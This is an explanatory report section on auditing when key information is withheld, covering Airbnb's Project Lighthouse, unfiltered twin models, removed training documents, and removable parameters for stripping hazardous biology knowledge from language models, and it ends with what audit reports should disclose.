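*Fair Learning with Private Demographic Data* (2020) covers the related problem of training and auditing models when people's group labels are private. Applicants can protect themselves by randomising their answers, for example with an app that reports the wrong group 20% of the time. Nobody can then be sure of any applicant's group. The random errors shrink the measured gap between groups, but the auditor can correct for this because the error rate is known exactly, which is seldom true of imputed attributes.

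### Airbnb's Project Lighthouse

Airbnb has used a system of this kind in the United States since 2020 to find out whether hosts turn away Black guests more often than white guests, without keeping a record of each guest's race. These decisions are made by hosts rather than a model, but a lender could separate its records in much the same way.

*Measuring discrepancies in Airbnb guest acceptance rates using anonymized demographic data* (Basu, Berman and colleagues, 2022) describes how Airbnb anonymizes its records of guest acceptances and rejections. The company's anti-discrimination team counts how often hosts accepted and rejected each guest, then alters the counts until at least *k* guests share every combination. For example, a guest with one acceptance and one rejection and a guest with one acceptance and two rejections might both be recorded as having 1 acceptance and 1.5 rejections.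 Software replaces each guest's account number with a random one and deletes the link between the two.

An outside research partner receives the random numbers with guests' first names and photos, in an encrypted file that Airbnb can no longer open. People at the partner judge what race each guest appears to be, since hosts react to appearances. Airbnb didn't use BISG, the method based on surnames and addresses, because preliminary research by Airbnb found BISG too inaccurate for this purpose. The partner returns only the random numbers and the perceived races. Airbnb joins these to the blurred counts, deletes the random numbers, and keeps the result for at most 30 days.

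If every guest with the same booking history were perceived as white, anyone who knew a guest's history could still infer that guest's perceived race. The software therefore randomly changes some labels so that each set of matching records includes at least two perceived races.

This protection makes small differences harder to detect. Basu and colleagues simulated experiments with 150,000 to 600,000 booking requests, running each set-up 1,000 times. The smallest change in the gap that they could reliably detect grew by up to 0.25 percentage points with *k* at 5 or 10, and by 0.25 to 0.5 points with *k* at 100. Airbnb can make up for this by using larger samples, but a small lender could not.

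According to Fortune's *Airbnb discrimination study finds evidence of racial bias* (2022), the 2021 findings came from a random sample of 750,000 booking requests. Airbnb's *2024 Project Lighthouse Update* (2024) compares those findings with results for 2023.

| Perceived race | Successful bookings, 2021 | Successful bookings, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| White | 94.1% | 96.2% |
| Black | 91.4% | 94.8% |
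| Gap | 2.7 points | 1.4 points |

The gap nearly halved, but partly because bookings became more successful for everyone. In 2021, guests perceived as Black were 46% more likely than guests perceived as white to have a booking fail, and in 2023 they were still 37% more likely. Airbnb partly credits changes it made, such as letting more guests book without a host's approval. It had also learned from Lighthouse that guests perceived as Black or Latino had fewer reviews, which made their bookings less likely to succeed. We can't tell from the before-and-after figures how much any one change contributed.

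Lighthouse keeps race out of Airbnb's accounts, but it is not an independent audit. Airbnb chooses the data, calculates the gap and decides what to publish, while the research partner sees only names and photos. Because Airbnb destroys the links and deletes the data, a later auditor could not recheck the 2021 figure or find out why hosts rejected particular guests. Gillis and Spiess propose that a regulator test pricing rules on its own set of borrowers. This avoids the problem because the regulator can keep its records.

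### Unfiltered twins and removed documents

Ideally, the developer of a filtered language model would also train a second model in the same way on unfiltered data, and the auditor would give both models the same tests. If the unfiltered model also does badly on a test, that test is too hard to show what the filter achieved.

EleutherAI's *deep-ignorance-unfiltered* is a public example of an unfiltered counterpart to the filtered models in O'Brien and colleagues' experiments. Anyone can download all of these models. Their training settings are identical, although the filtered models were trained on a little of their text more than once to reach the same total amount. EleutherAI also released versions saved throughout training, so auditors can see when the models' abilities began to differ.

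Even with an unfiltered twin for comparison, an auditor can misread a difference between the models. On LAMBADA, a test of text comprehension, the unfiltered model scored 47.1%, one filtered model scored 47.3% and another scored 54.1%. The filter was supposed to remove biology, so the seven-point difference may have come from chance or from other text it removed. An auditor would need several pairs of models to determine which. These models also were not trained to follow instructions, so comparing them measures their knowledge but not how a finished chatbot would behave.

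Training a twin of a leading commercial model would roughly double the training cost. A developer could train a smaller pair instead, but Rathi and Radford found that filtering had a larger effect on larger models, so results from the smaller pair might underestimate the filter's effect on the commercial model.

Keeping the removed documents costs far less. The auditor can read a sample to see what the filter removed by mistake, or fine-tune the filtered model on the removed documents to see how quickly the knowledge comes back. OpenAI did not try this fine-tuning with gpt-oss. To fine-tune a model, the auditor needs the developer's permission and either the model's weights or a way to train it on the developer's computers.

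A log of the documents is safer to share than the documents themselves. It can record each document's source, its filter score and a hash, which is a short code calculated from the text. An auditor who has a particular dangerous paper can calculate its hash and look for it in the log, but this search would miss a copy with even one changed character, because that copy would have a different hash.

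The auditor also needs a sample of what the filter kept. If the auditor reads 3,000 documents chosen at random and finds nothing dangerous, then statistically up to about 1 in 1,000 of the documents could still be dangerous. The web collection that EleutherAI used has about 410 million documents, so the filter could have missed as many as 410,000. The auditor would probably find mistakes much faster by reading documents that scored just below the filter's threshold.

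### Removable parameters

Some researchers have tried to get both versions of a model from one training run by confining what it learns about a subject to parameters that the developer can later remove. *Gradient Routing* (2024) directed what a model learned from 20 virology-related words and word fragments into 80 units in each of eight layers. After the researchers removed those units and retrained the model on some virology, its prediction error was still 0.182 higher on biology texts, but only 0.032 higher on ordinary web pages.

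*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025), a project from Anthropic's fellowship programme, developed this into a method called selective gradient masking. The developer reserves a small part of each layer for the unwanted subject. Training on documents labelled as belonging to that subject changes only the reserved part. The developer switches that part off when training on documents labelled harmless, so the rest of the model learns to work without it. Training on unlabelled documents can change any part of the model. After training, the developer keeps one copy of the model as it is and sets the reserved parameters to zero in another.

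The researchers tested this by removing biology from a model with 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia. The model then needed 92 million tokens of biology text to match an unfiltered model's grasp of biology, the same amount as a model trained without biology or any related subject. A model treated with RMU, a common unlearning method, needed only 13 million. The researchers' method required 5% to 6% more computation for the model to learn everything else equally well.

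The method also tolerates labelling mistakes. In another experiment, the researchers trained a model on children's stories in English and Spanish and tried to confine Spanish to the reserved part. They left a fifth of the Spanish text unlabelled, so a filter would have let all 144 million of those tokens through. After they removed the reserved part, the model was only as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on about one million tokens of it. Once the reserved part has begun to specialise in Spanish, most of what the model learns from unlabelled Spanish seems to be stored there too.

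In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) gave their main model separate removable modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. A developer can switch the four modules on and off in any combination, so one training run produces 16 versions of the model. An auditor could compare these versions to check whether a low score on a cybersecurity test comes from the missing cybersecurity module. In models of up to 5 billion parameters, the results stayed close to those of data filtering. But the researchers measured only how well the models predicted text, and they don't know whether later training to follow instructions would weaken the separation between modules.

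Those methods require training a model from scratch. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) instead adapted models that were already trained. They used mixture-of-experts models, which send each word to a few of many small networks called experts. They added new experts, trained them on the dangerous subject while training the old ones on general text, and then removed the new ones. They also applied a light version of RMU to the remaining model. The table shows scores on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology, before any further training.

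| Model | Original | With the added experts | Without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 83.2% | 80.8% | 32.4% |
| Intern-S2 | 83.4% | 61.9% | 29.6% |
| Gemma 4 | 78.9% | 71.0% | 33.6% |

The version with the added experts is a good stand-in for an unfiltered twin of Qwen3.5 but a poor one for Intern-S2, where it scores more than 20 points below the original model. An auditor who compared only the two new versions of Intern-S2 would underestimate the original model's knowledge.

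Removing the experts also had a smaller effect than it appears to have in the table. In Intern-S2, it lowered the score from 79.4% to 64.3%, and the RMU step then lowered it to 29.6%. RMU suppresses knowledge in parameters that the public model keeps, so an auditor should test whether that knowledge can be recovered.

Jin and colleagues report that after ordinary fine-tuning on 250 million tokens, the score of their version of Qwen3.5 rose only to 42.8%, while that of a version treated with RMU alone rose from 44.1% to 78.3%. But they fine-tuned their version with the added experts in place and removed them afterwards, so the experts could have absorbed biology knowledge that the training brought back. The public version doesn't include the experts, so this comparison doesn't show how well it would resist fine-tuning by someone who downloads it.

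### The danger of keeping a copy

An unfiltered twin has the abilities the developer wanted to withhold, and a thief could use it without any retraining. Removable modules are even easier to steal because they are small. In Roland and colleagues' model with 800 million parameters, each module had 49 million parameters and would fit in a file of about 100 megabytes. If the rest of the model were public, a thief could restore the missing subject with that file alone.

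The removed documents may also be dangerous. O'Brien and colleagues argue that an attacker would find good training data harder to get than computing power. An archive of the most hazardous documents, already sorted from billions of harmless pages, would supply that data. Many of the documents are probably still on the web, but collecting them again would take time and expertise.

The acceptable risk depends on what the model could do. EleutherAI's unfiltered twin contains little hazardous biology, so publishing it gives researchers a useful comparison at little risk. A twin of a leading model might give real help to someone making a weapon. Its developer could keep it on secure in-house computers, let auditors run tests there, and release only the scores. Auditors could also read the removed documents there and take away only the log.

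Such limits make the audit less independent, because the auditor has to trust that the developer is running the right model. The auditor can check this to some extent by bringing private questions and by fine-tuning both versions. For many audits, fine-tuning the filtered model on a sample of the removed documents may be enough, in which case the developer doesn't need a twin.

### What an audit report should disclose

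Readers can't interpret an audit unless they know what information the model lacked and what the auditors had. The next table compares what a reader would need with what two public documents provide. Both documents present results that depend on withheld information, though neither is a full audit report.

| What readers need to know | EleutherAI's page for its unfiltered model | Airbnb's 2024 update |
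|---|---|---|
| What was withheld, and from whom | Lists which filter each model had at each stage of training | Does not explain who could see perceived race |
| What the auditors used for comparison | Gives scores for filtered and unfiltered models | Gives rates for each group but not how it assigned people to groups |
| What the test measures | Explains which questions it dropped and why | Defines a successful booking |
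| How precise the results are | Gives the number of questions but no margins of error | Gives neither sample sizes nor margins of error |

EleutherAI puts some important details in the research paper rather than the summary, including the share of documents removed and the results of fine-tuning. Airbnb also describes its method in a separate technical paper. A reader who sees only the summary could easily overestimate how certain the figures are.

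A report on a filtered model should also state whether the auditors could fine-tune it, how much data and computation they used, and whether they had access to search or documents. A report on a lender should explain how the auditors knew each applicant's group and list the controls in every regression. New York's report on the Apple Card left out both the explanation and the list.

Auditors should also name the tests they could not run. Results such as "we found no proxy discrimination" or "the model failed our virology test" mean little if the auditors had no repayment records in the first case, or could only ask the model questions in the second. Finally, they should state who still holds the withheld information and how long they will keep it, so that other auditors know whether the work can be repeated.
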